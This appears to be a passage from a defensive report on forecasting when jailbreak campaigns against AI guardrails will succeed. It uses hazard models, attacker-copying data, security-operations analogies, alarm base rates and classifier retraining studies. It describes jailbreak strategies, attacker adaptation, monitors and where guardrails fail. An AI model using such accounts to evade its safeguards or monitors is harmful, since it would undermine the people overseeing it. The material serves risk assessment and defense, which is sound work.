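This resembles the falling hazard of an attacker who repeats themselves, possibly because of the experiment's design. A separate model wrote all ten strategies before the attack began, so the attacker could learn within a strategy but not apply those lessons to the next. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who spends weeks improving a single approach.

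Attacks can reach the same final success rate at different speeds, so Talokar and colleagues also add up the cumulative share of prompts broken after each strategy. Suppose two models both end with half of the prompts broken. The total over ten strategies is 5 if the first strategy broke all of those prompts, and 0.5 if the tenth did. A deployer has far less time to react in the first case.

The researchers also estimated hazard ratios, which measure how much a factor multiplies the hazard. For attacks on Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio for Urdu relative to English had a 95% interval of 1.18 to 2.08, so Urdu made a jailbreak more likely at each step. For Telugu on Qwen3-Next, the interval was 0.44 to 0.74. They attribute this lower hazard mainly to the agent's mistakes with its tools, which kept it from finishing the tasks, rather than to better refusals. For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly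 from English.

A hazard ratio multiplies the exponent in the earlier forecast. If a feature of a campaign doubles the hazard on every attempt, the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts becomes 1 − 0.5^0.8, or 43%. But the ratios from this research varied so much between models that a deployer would need to estimate its own.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, tracked the hazard of a wrong answer, not a jailbreak, at each turn of a conversation. Nine models answered a factual question correctly, then received up to eight follow-ups meant to change their answer, for example by claiming that experts disagreed.

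An abrupt change of subject between consecutive prompts sharply increased the hazard, with a ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. This ratio is only a rough average because the effect varied over the conversation. The total change since the start appeared to protect the models, which the researchers interpret as adaptation. Part of this apparent protection may arise simply because conversations that last longer accumulate more change. A statistical model that uses whole-conversation totals can then make the accumulated change look like a cause of survival when it is a result.

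Li and colleagues turned their model into a monitor that calculates the risk over the next two turns:

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

Here S(t) is the estimated chance of getting past turn t without an error. In a test on 140 recorded conversations, the monitor gave a warning before the error in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead time of two turns. It also gave a warning in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail.

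Most conversations in that test ended in failure, which wouldn't be true of a deployer's traffic. If only 1% of conversations ended in failure, about 4% of the alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Nobody has shown that the monitor's signals predict jailbreaks, and a patient attacker may avoid abrupt changes of subject.

### Changes that void a forecast

A forecast can become badly wrong overnight if someone publishes a working jailbreak. Suppose 50 of the next day's 200 attempts use a published prompt that works 1% of the time. The chance of a breach that day is about 40%, compared with the 7% forecast earlier.

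In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how quickly attackers copy one another. They analysed 563,349 records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but never reached them. The first day accounted for 81% of all reuse of successful attacks within two weeks.

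Players reused only about 1% of near misses, close to the 0.7% for ordinary failures. In a near miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but went on to say more, so the game scored it as a failure. If attackers elsewhere behave similarly, the forecast changes with the first success rather than with near misses, and a deployer may have only hours before others copy that success.

Customers of a commercial chatbot can't read each other's prompts, so they rely on forums and publications for attacks to copy. Most of the players who reused attacks were already attacking, which suggests that publication may change which techniques appear in a log more than it changes the number of attackers.

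Updating a guardrail also invalidates the forecast. After players in the game changed a beaten defence, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to the same attacks on other players. An update can instead weaken the guardrail, as may have happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Franco's tests.

The hazard can rise even if the guardrail and the known techniques stay the same, because attackers can use better models to write their prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, after fine-tuning the attacking models to remove their refusals. It counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and used the best of four attack methods for each pair.

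Success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Panfilov and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a share x is log(x / (1 − x)). Their median curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

If the target scores 80% and the best available attacker scores 62%, the curve predicts success on about 9% of requests. If someone releases an open-weight model that also scores 80%, the prediction rises to 31%, although the deployer's system has not changed. Upgrading the target to a model that scores 85% would then lower it to about 20%.

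These percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts for a current system. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicts, probably because of heavier safety training. The curve may also underestimate a small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks, since its test score wouldn't reflect that skill. The researchers recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

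### When to restart the count

After a change, the deployer has to decide how many of the old failures still count.

| Change | What to do with the earlier failures |
|---|---|
| More or fewer attempts arrive, of the same kind | Keep the count and update the daily rate |
| The deployer updates the model, a classifier or a threshold | Restart, then recover what evidence it can by replaying old prompts |
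| Attackers adopt a new technique | Start a separate count for it and keep the old count for the old technique |
| Someone releases a much stronger open-weight model | Retest with that model as the attacker, and restart if the results differ |
| The trend test suggests learning | Stop using the formula for attackers who repeat themselves |
| A breach occurs | End the forecast for that request and refit α and β for the others |

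With α = 0.4 and β = 4, resetting the failure count n from 1,000 to zero raises the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts from 24% to 89%. That increase would be absurd after an update that hardly affects the guardrail. A compromise is to count each old failure as a fraction of a new one. If each counts as a tenth, n becomes 100 and the chance is about 61%.

The deployer can replay the old prompts on the new version to decide what fraction of the count to keep. If the prompts fail as reliably as they did before, the deployer can keep most of the count. If some of them now work, the fraction should be zero. The replays test only the old prompts, so the update could still have introduced a weakness that none of them exploit.

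### Stating the forecast

Unlike a single date, the probability of a breach within a given period can express all of this uncertainty. The table gives that probability for a request on which 1,000 attempts have failed, with 200 attempts a day at the start. The last column assumes that the attacker's improvements double the hazard every 1,000 attempts, as in the earlier example.

| Period | Repeating, steady rate | Repeating, rate doubles weekly | Learning, steady rate |
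|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 36% | 61% |
| 14 days | 41% | 54% | 97% |
| 30 days | 54% | 77% | Over 99% |

A forecaster who isn't sure which column applies can weight them. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the forecast for the next seven days is 37%. The weights are partly a judgement, so the forecaster should record them with the result. If a trend test later showed signs of learning, the forecaster would increase the weight on the last column, which would raise the forecast.

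Forecasters also have to state whether they assume that the attack continues. The table is based on that assumption. If the attacker has a 5% chance of giving up at the end of each day, the 30-day figure in the first column falls from 54% to about 38%. The higher figure is more useful for deciding whether to restrict the account, and the lower one for planning next month's staffing.

A complete statement might read: "There is a 37% chance that this campaign will obtain a level 4 answer to this request by 12 December, if it continues and we don't change the guardrail. We will withdraw this forecast if a new technique appears."

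## How security teams use warning signs, and how often the signs were right

Network defenders have kept logs of failed attacks for decades, and a few researchers have checked what followed those attacks. Their results are the closest available evidence on whether failed attacks can predict successful ones.

### From a failed attack to an analyst

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network and responds to attacks. Firewalls, login servers and other sensors send records to a central system, which groups related records, such as all those from one internet address, and raises an alert when a group matches a rule. An analyst then triages the alert, deciding quickly whether it is false, harmless or worth investigating. If it looks serious, the analyst passes it to more experienced staff, who can isolate a machine or disable an account.

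People review very few security records. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin (2015) reported 1.75 billion sensor events and 1.2 million blocked web connections a day. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025), which compares ways of finding suspicious traffic, says an analyst may be able to investigate five leads in a shift, but not a hundred. At five leads per shift, 100 shifts a day would cover 500 leads, or one for every 3.5 million of Lockheed Martin's events.

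The security publication Risky Business reports that machines scanning or attacking the whole internet trigger a significant percentage of the alerts that analysts see. GreyNoise, a company whose sensors attract and record this traffic, sells data that helps teams filter it out. Expel's *Evaluating GreyNoise* describes using the data to give analysts more context and shorten triage. An address that attacks everybody is probably not targeting one company in particular, so a security team can usually give failed attacks from that address a low priority.

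A deployer could similarly give a low priority to copies of a famous jailbreak, once replays have confirmed that its guardrail reliably blocks them.

### Many failures, then a success

A standard alert rule triggers on many failed logins followed by a successful one, such as ten failures on one account within ten minutes and then a success. Failed logins alone are common because people forget passwords and phones keep trying old ones, and successful logins are even more common. The combination is more suspicious because somebody may have guessed the password.

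This alert is an indicator rather than a precursor because it does not warn the team before the break-in. The team can still prevent harm by closing the account before the intruder takes anything.

A forecast would have to estimate the chance that the next guess succeeds. Suppose an attacker tries a list of M passwords in random order, and the chance that the right one is on the list is q. After n failures, the hazard is:

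q / (M − qn)

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 passwords, with a 50% chance (q) that the right one is on it. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the next guess works, rises from 0.005% at the start to about 0.009% after 9,000 failures. Each failure eliminates one password, which raises the hazard rate, but also makes it less likely that the right password is on the list, which lowers it. A failed prompt isn't eliminated in the same way, because the model may answer it differently next time.

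A deployer could write a similar rule that raises an alert when an account gets several refusals and then an answer on the same subject. This would be harder to apply than the login rule, because a password check is exact, whereas a judge can be wrong about an answer. Innocent users also rephrase questions that a guardrail has wrongly refused, so many of the alerts would be false.

### Reconstructing a stopped attack

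Blocking an attack early leaves the defender knowing little about what the attacker would have done next. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked at Lockheed Martin, proposed a remedy in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious software into a file, such as a PDF.
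3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the file uses a software flaw to run the attacker's code.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, a program that lets the attacker return.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data or does other damage.

When defenders detect an intrusion at one stage, they can assume that the earlier stages succeeded and look for traces of them. Hutchins and colleagues also tell defenders to work out what the later stages would have been. If a filter blocks an email because of its sender, an analyst should still open the attachment in a safe environment. It might contain a new exploit or backdoor that the filter would miss if the email came from another sender. MITRE (2012), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, likewise recommended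 analysing the whole chain afterwards to find indicators.

Their example is a series of three emails that Lockheed Martin stopped in March 2009.

| Part of the attack | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Network address | X | Y | Y |
| Exploit | Known PDF flaw | Same | Previously unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Encryption of the hidden files | Method 1, key 1 | Same | Method 1, key 2 |
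| Backdoor | Program P | Same | Same |

The third email had a different sender, subject and set of recipients. It also exploited a zero-day, a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch in May. The defenders still linked the email to the earlier ones and stopped it, because the attacker had reused the network address, encryption method and backdoor. They knew about the encryption method and backdoor only because they had analyzed attachments they had already blocked.

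This case is good evidence that studying failed attacks can help stop later ones, but weaker evidence about forecasting. The defenders could expect the attacker to reuse some tools, but they had no estimate of when the next email would arrive or how likely it was to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues also chose the case to illustrate the benefits of their method, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

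Reused tools can also connect attacks on different products. In October 2025, scanning of login pages for Palo Alto Networks products rose sharply. According to ThaiCERT's *Massive 500% Surge in Scanning Activity Targeting Palo Alto Networks Login Portals* (2025), the scanners' encrypted connections had the same technical fingerprint as earlier scans of Cisco firewalls, which had come shortly before the disclosure of two zero-days. The match suggested that the same people, or at least the same tools, were involved, but it didn't show that anyone had found a new flaw in the Palo Alto products.

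### Surges before vulnerability disclosures

GreyNoise has tried to turn this kind of pattern into a general warning. *Early Warning Signals*, which it published in July 2025, covered 216 spikes in attacks on edge devices since September 2024. Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways, connect an organisation's network to the internet. GreyNoise reported that a new vulnerability in the same technology became public within three weeks after 50% of the spikes, and within six weeks after 80%.

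Many of the attacks used flaws that were years old. In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's vice president of data science, suggested that attackers may use old exploits to find out which devices an organisation has, knowing that defenders ignore such attempts, and save the list until they have a new exploit. He called this a hypothesis and said the study had found correlation, not causation.

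The second study, *Ten Days Before Zero*, covered 18 vendors over 103 days, from December 2025 to March 2026, and found 104 surges. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that about half of them were followed by a disclosure within three weeks, and nearly two thirds within six. But GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* gives a three-week figure of 78%. The figures agree if the 78% refers only to the 68 surges that were followed by a disclosure from the same vendor.

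| Time from surge to disclosure | Surges, approximately | Share of the 68 | Share of all 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 days | 33 | 49% | 32% |
| Up to 21 days | 53 | 78% | 51% |
| Up to six weeks | 68 | 100% | 65% |

A defender who has just seen a surge needs the last column, because nobody yet knows whether a disclosure will follow. The 2025 figure of 80% may have a similar problem, because GreyNoise's web page for that report describes it as a share of "pre-disclosure spikes", which could exclude spikes that no disclosure followed.

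The median lead time also differs by source. GreyNoise gives 11 days, while CyberScoop's *Network 'background noise' may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* gives nine. The 11-day figure fits all 68 surges, since 33 of them, slightly fewer than half, came within ten days of the disclosure. The nine-day figure may cover only the 53 surges with a disclosure within three weeks. The median for that group must be ten days or less, because those 33 surges are more than half of the 53.

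### How many matches chance would produce

A vendor that often discloses vulnerabilities will disclose one soon after almost any date. If disclosures come at random, on average once every D days, the chance of at least one within t days is:

1 − e^(−t/D)

The table compares GreyNoise's results with an imaginary vendor that discloses once every 30 days on average, whatever attackers do.

| Time after the surge | 2025 study | 2026 study | Imaginary vendor |
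|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Not given | 32% | 28% |
| Three weeks | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Six weeks | 80% | 65% | 75% |

The lead time also looks similar. Among the imaginary vendor's disclosures within six weeks of an arbitrary date, the median wait is about 14 days, compared with GreyNoise's 11. The percentages therefore mean little without a comparison with chance. The surges may still be useful, because the real vendors may disclose less often than once a month.

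GreyNoise made such a comparison in 2026 and describes its statistical testing as rigorous, but its summaries give no test results. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports that the three-week matches were "36% more than would normally occur by chance". If this is a relative increase, chance alone would produce a match rate of about 38%, or 39 of the 53 matches. If it means 36 percentage points, chance would produce a rate of only 15%, or about 16 matches.

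The relative reading seems more likely. The 68 surges preceded 33 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per vendor every two months. At that rate, about 30% of three-week periods would contain a disclosure. The figure would be higher if some disclosures had no surge before them, and lower if several vulnerabilities were announced on the same day.

The matches also aren't independent. GreyNoise counted eight surges before one Cisco disclosure and six before one SonicWall disclosure, so two disclosures may account for 14 of the 68 matches. Rudis said that fewer than 30 vulnerabilities accounted for around 200 spikes in the 2025 study. The evidence is therefore closer to a few dozen cases than to hundreds.

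GreyNoise describes the Cisco surges as a countdown because the gaps between them shrank as the disclosure approached. In the last 18 days before the disclosure, the number of sessions rose while the number of addresses fell by 81% to 95%, which GreyNoise interprets as a shift from broad scanning to a few determined attackers. A defender who saw the third surge couldn't have known that five more were coming. Testing the countdown as a warning would require counting how often surges bunched together without a disclosure following.

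Differences between types of attack are uncertain for the same reason. A disclosure followed 57% of the 42 scanning surges but 42% (five) of the 12 surges in attempts to run code on the devices. If a disclosure had followed two more of those 12, the rate would have been 58%.

### Problems with using the surges as an alarm

The 2025 definition of a spike can't be applied on the day it happens. According to HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploitation Attempts Spikes as an Early Indicator*, the number of attacking addresses on day t, x_t, had to pass two tests:

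x_t > median + 2 × IQR

x_t > μ + 2σ

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the daily counts. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the period from 14 days before the spike to 14 days after it. A defender would have to wait two weeks after a spike to calculate them, and by then many of the disclosures would already have happened. A live alarm could use only earlier days, so it would select different spikes and might have a different success rate.

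The researchers also chose which technologies to include after looking at the data. Rudis said they dropped some, including D-Link and Linksys, because attacks on them were constant or they had too many vulnerabilities to reveal a pattern. Removing vendors with very frequent disclosures is sensible because it reduces chance matches, but choosing technologies because they show a pattern makes the pattern look stronger. Rudis also said the report omitted a more complex graph that included the spikes outside the six-week window.

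The 2026 study is a better test because it used a new period and more vendors. The six-week rate fell from 80% to 65%. However, the study didn't test the same alarm as the 2025 study, which counted addresses. GreyNoise now considers the number of sessions the main signal, and it tells defenders not to assume a vulnerability is coming when only the number of addresses rises.

Even a correct warning predicts only that a vendor will disclose a flaw. Attackers may not have exploited that flaw, and they can break in through older ones. The useful lead time may also be shorter than 11 days. A GreyNoise press release (2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that exploitation begins on average seven days before disclosure. If that average applied to these flaws, an 11-day warning of disclosure would come only about four days before the first attacks.

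A surge can also point to the wrong product. GreyNoise had tracked one IP address since early July 2026 because of attacks on products from Palo Alto, Ubiquiti, Citrix and others. On 31 August, an attacker using that address developed and used exploits for the print-management software PaperCut, with the help of AI. The earlier attacks were a reason to distrust the address, but a warning based on which vendors they targeted would have sent defenders to the wrong software.

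GreyNoise has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells early warnings of disclosures. Its founder, Andrew Morris, told CyberScoop that the pattern was "like clockwork now". The report gives a better, more cautious description, presenting its findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic", according to SC Media. A modest improvement on chance may justify cheap precautions, such as keeping more logs or having staff ready to install a patch, but it doesn't forecast a breach at a particular organisation.

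### Port scans before attacks

Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005) measured attacks directly in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors to an attack*. A port scan checks which of a computer's network services accept connections, and a vulnerability scan checks whether a service has a known flaw. Many security experts assumed that attackers would scan a computer before attacking it.

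The researchers connected two computers to the University of Maryland's network and recorded traffic for 48 days. Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005) reports that both computers ran Windows 2000, with 25 known vulnerabilities left unpatched. For each address that attacked, the researchers checked whether it had scanned the computer first.

Of 760 attacking addresses, 381 (50%) had not scanned at all and 28 (4%) had run only a port scan, according to a news report quoted by a reader of Schneier's *Are Port Scans Precursors to Attack?* (2005). The University of Maryland (2005) puts the share with only a port scan at around 5%. Another 39% of attacks came after both a port scan and a vulnerability scan.

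These figures show what share of attacks had a warning sign. A defender who has just seen a scan needs to know what share of scans lead to an attack. If there were 100 attacks and only five port scans, but an attack followed every scan, a port scan would be an excellent warning even though 95% of attacks had no scan before them.

InternetNews' *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005) reports that an attack followed 21% of vulnerability scans on their own and 71% of combined port and vulnerability scans. The combination was a fairly reliable warning, but it came before only 39% of attacks.

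The exact percentages are doubtful because of how the researchers classified traffic. They counted a connection with 5 or fewer data packets as a port scan and one with 6 to 12 as a vulnerability scan. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that some attacks consist of a single packet, so many of the supposed port scans may have been attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the analysis was too simple.

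The study would also fail to link a scan to an attack if the attacker used a different address for each, so the true share of attacks without a scan could be lower than 50%. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, said the results might depend on how the team had set up the test and suggested repeating it elsewhere. Two deliberately vulnerable computers may attract more careless, automated attacks than a well-defended company does.

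### What applies to guardrails

The method of Hutchins and colleagues transfers best to AI guardrails. A deployer can replay a blocked prompt with the input classifier switched off, much as a security team opens a blocked attachment. Brown and colleagues found that people developing jailbreaks also reuse parts of their prompts, even across accounts, so a deployer can look for those parts in later attempts.

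The kill chain fits AI guardrails less well. In March 2009 the attacker took 19 days to return with a new exploit, and a successful email would still have had to install a backdoor and contact a server before the attacker could steal anything. A jailbreak can pass every guardrail and obtain the answer in a single request. If it fails, the attacker can send another version within seconds at almost no cost, so the deployer may have no time to respond between the first warning and the breach.

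With AI models, reconnaissance is also hard to separate from the attack. Unlike a port scan, which can't steal a file, a prompt sent only to see whether the model refuses may get a full answer. Attackers can skip reconnaissance by copying a jailbreak that already works. In the Maryland experiment, half of the attacking addresses similarly attacked without scanning first.

The stages of an attack matter more when the attacker needs many answers, as OpenAI expects for biological and chemical weapons. A minor breach early in such a campaign could be a precursor to a severe one, and the deployer might have days to respond. But the deployer would first have to notice the minor breach, which is harder than noticing a vendor's public announcement.

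GreyNoise can compare attacks on many organisations because it has sensors across the internet. A deployer sees only the attempts on its own service, so a surge could come from a new technique or just from a popular post about its model. Companies that pooled their logs could check whether the same prompts were appearing elsewhere, although privacy promises to customers would limit what they could share.

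A deployer can still run a version of the port-scan experiment on its own log, counting how many breaches followed a near miss and how many near misses were followed by a breach. Suppose that 3,000 of last year's 100,000 campaigns contained a near miss, and that 12 of those later caused a breach, as did 28 of the other 97,000. Near misses preceded only 30% of the breaches, and only 0.4% of the campaigns with a near miss went on to cause one. But the rate for campaigns without a near miss was 0.03%, so a breach was about 14 times as likely in campaigns that had one. This comparison is reliable only if reviewers find breaches equally well in both groups. If they read campaigns with near misses more closely, they will find more of the breaches there, and the ratio will be too high.

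## Setting alarms, responding and scoring the forecasts

Very few campaigns end in a breach, so a warning sign can be a false alarm nearly every time even if a breach is many times more likely when it appears. Before acting on a forecast, a deployer has to work out how often its alarm would be right and what the downsides of responding would be.

### How rare breaches limit an alarm

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. For the same reason, Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting network intrusions.

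Suppose 10 of 10,000 campaigns will lead to a breach. An alarm with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 9 of the 10, along with about 500 of the other 9,990. Its precision is 9 in 509, or 1.8%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 3.5%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

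Few single alarms are that accurate, but a deployer can apply a second, more expensive check to the campaigns the first alarm flags. A reviewer might read the whole campaign, or the deployer might replay its prompts on an isolated copy of the system. The table assumes this check confirms 90% of real warnings and 2% of false ones.

| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
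| Campaigns flagged | 509 | 18 |
| Would lead to a breach | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms | 500 | 10 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 45% |
| Breaches missed | 1 | 2 |

At $500 per campaign, the second check costs about $250,000. Using it on all 10,000 campaigns would cost $5 million.

The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to a toxicologist's vocabulary, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirmed 40% of them instead of 2%, precision would be only 4%.

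Anthropic's two-stage classifiers apply the same principle to single requests. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses about 1% extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production-grade version needs a fortieth of the compute of their baseline exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of a breach if the deployer does nothing, L the loss from a breach, C the cost of a response, and r the fraction by which the response cuts the chance of a breach. The response is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than C, which means that p has to exceed:

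C / (rL)

A response that costs $20,000 and halves the chance of a $1 million loss is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 4%. In the example, that chance is 1.8% when only the first check raises an alarm, which is too low to justify the response, and 45% when both checks flag the campaign.

| Policy | Cost of checks and responses | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
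| Respond to every alarm from the first check | $10.2 million | $4.5 million | −$5.7 million |
| Respond only after the second check | $0.6 million | $4.05 million | +$3.4 million |

A cheaper response has a lower threshold. If limiting an account's requests costs $100 and cuts the chance of a breach by a fifth, it is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.05%, so the first alarm is enough to justify it. The cost has to include the harm to innocent users, who will be most of the people affected.

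Breaches also differ in severity, so the forecaster should multiply each possible loss by its probability. Suppose a campaign has a 3% chance of causing a $1 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected losses are $30,000 and $100,000, so the less likely loss adds more to the total. Halving both chances would reduce the total by $65,000, which justifies a $20,000 response. If the forecaster counted only the $1 million loss, the reduction would be $15,000, too little to justify the response.

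Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes matching the company's response to the severity of a jailbreak. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. This rule applies to jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so a forecaster who wanted to use it would have to estimate the severity of one that nobody has found yet.

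### Harms too large to wait for an alarm

If a breach would cost $10 billion, the $20,000 response is worthwhile when the probability of a breach exceeds four in a million. In the example, one campaign in a thousand leads to a breach, so the deployer should respond to every campaign, whether or not an alarm has fired. A response that applies to everyone all the time is a standing defence, such as a classifier that screens every request.

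An alarm is also a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. It misses some campaigns, and an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt gives no warning. Discussing novel chemical and biological weapons in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that rare catastrophes are "hard to get early warning signs of and respond to iteratively", and gave this as a reason for prevention.

The safety margin around prohibited requests is one such defence. A jailbreak that only slightly weakens the classifier may unlock requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless, without unlocking the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. A jailbreak that reaches only the margin can be a useful precursor for forecasters because it reveals a weakness before anyone gets seriously harmful help.

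Defences can lapse without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A forecaster counting blocks would have found none in this traffic and might have concluded that nobody was attacking.

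Regular tests can reveal such gaps if they cover every route to the model. Anthropic sends identical sets of test prompts to its own service and to two cloud platforms, then checks that the classifiers block the same content on each. A deployer whose log shows few failed attacks could use a similar test to confirm that the guardrail is working.

### What each response changes

| Response | What it changes | Main drawback |
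|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The number of attempts per day, and how fast the attacker learns | The attacker can open more accounts |
| Stricter review | The chance that each attempt from the account succeeds | An innocent user gets more refusals |
| Suspension | Whether the account can make any attempts | The attacker may return under another identity, and the deployer loses track of the campaign |
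| Internal replay and red-teaming (authorised attacks) | The deployer's estimate of the risk | The attacker's chance of success stays the same until the deployer acts on the results |
| Retraining a classifier | The chance of success for everyone who uses the technique | The classifier may block more harmless requests, and the old forecast no longer applies |
| Withdrawing a feature | Whether anyone can attack through it | Every user loses the feature |

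A rate limit can be very effective against an attacker who only repeats themselves. In the earlier example of a request that had survived 1,000 attempts, 200 attempts a day gave a 30% chance of a breach within a week. A limit of 20 a day would lower that to about 5%, as long as the attacker couldn't make up the difference from other accounts.

Replay and red-teaming are most useful when the forecast is close to a threshold, because the result could change the decision. They help only if they finish before the attacker succeeds. Automation can save time. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and tested it against three generations of its production classifiers, using the same eight questions as its bug bounties.

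Retraining takes longer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but that putting it into production can take days. Anthropic expected to fix many vulnerabilities within 1 to 10 days, and allowed weeks or months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. In February 2026 it acknowledged that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

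The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an extreme example of withdrawal. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

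Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. A new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic is right about the severity, a targeted classifier would have dealt with the jailbreak with much less disruption than withdrawing the model for almost three weeks.

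### Retraining from a few successful attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a guardrail that nobody can break. They tested this with six attack strategies against three language models, each protected by an input classifier.

For each strategy, a defence received a small number of successful jailbreaks. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on them, aimed at different harmful requests, in a step the researchers call proliferation. They compared five ways of using this material:

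- writing text-matching rules that filter out similar prompts
- retraining the input classifier
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts
- showing the input classifier the most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

The researchers tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions it had not seen. Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

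Proliferation accounted for much of the benefit. Averaged across both kinds of attack, the success rate against the retrained classifier was 12% without the extra examples and about 1.3% with the full set. The researchers set the classifier's blocking threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more requests overall. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

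The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so the attackers in this experiment didn't respond to the new defence. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the system retrained itself might design attacks to exploit it. *Rapid Response* also starts only after the guardrail has failed. It relies on the deployer being able to recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which may be too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

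Anthropic later ran a test closer to what a deployer faces. It divided about 16,000 prompts from people paid to attack its classifiers into an earlier and a later half. A classifier trained on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by time matters because a random split would have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

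### Learning from blocked attempts

In the *Self-Evolving Defense* tests, fixed guardrails that had almost eliminated an attack failed in about a third of cases once the attacker adapted.

A guardrail classifier can keep learning from the prompts it blocks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a month of human-labelled prompts, then retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without human checks. Each prompt it flagged became a new example of a jailbreak. By training on slightly unusual versions of known jailbreaks, the classifier could learn to recognise even more unusual ones.

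Over ten months of data, weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did as well as retraining on correct labels. The method depends on attacks changing slowly, because the classifier labels a completely new technique harmless and then trains on that mistake.

Piet and colleagues added a second monitor to catch such techniques. When a response looks harmful, it separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. This monitor found some attacks that the weekly classifier missed, but it needs a successful attack to work from.

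The results probably overstate how well weekly retraining would work on a live service. The data come from 2023, and about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 published prompts, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to avoid the classifier.

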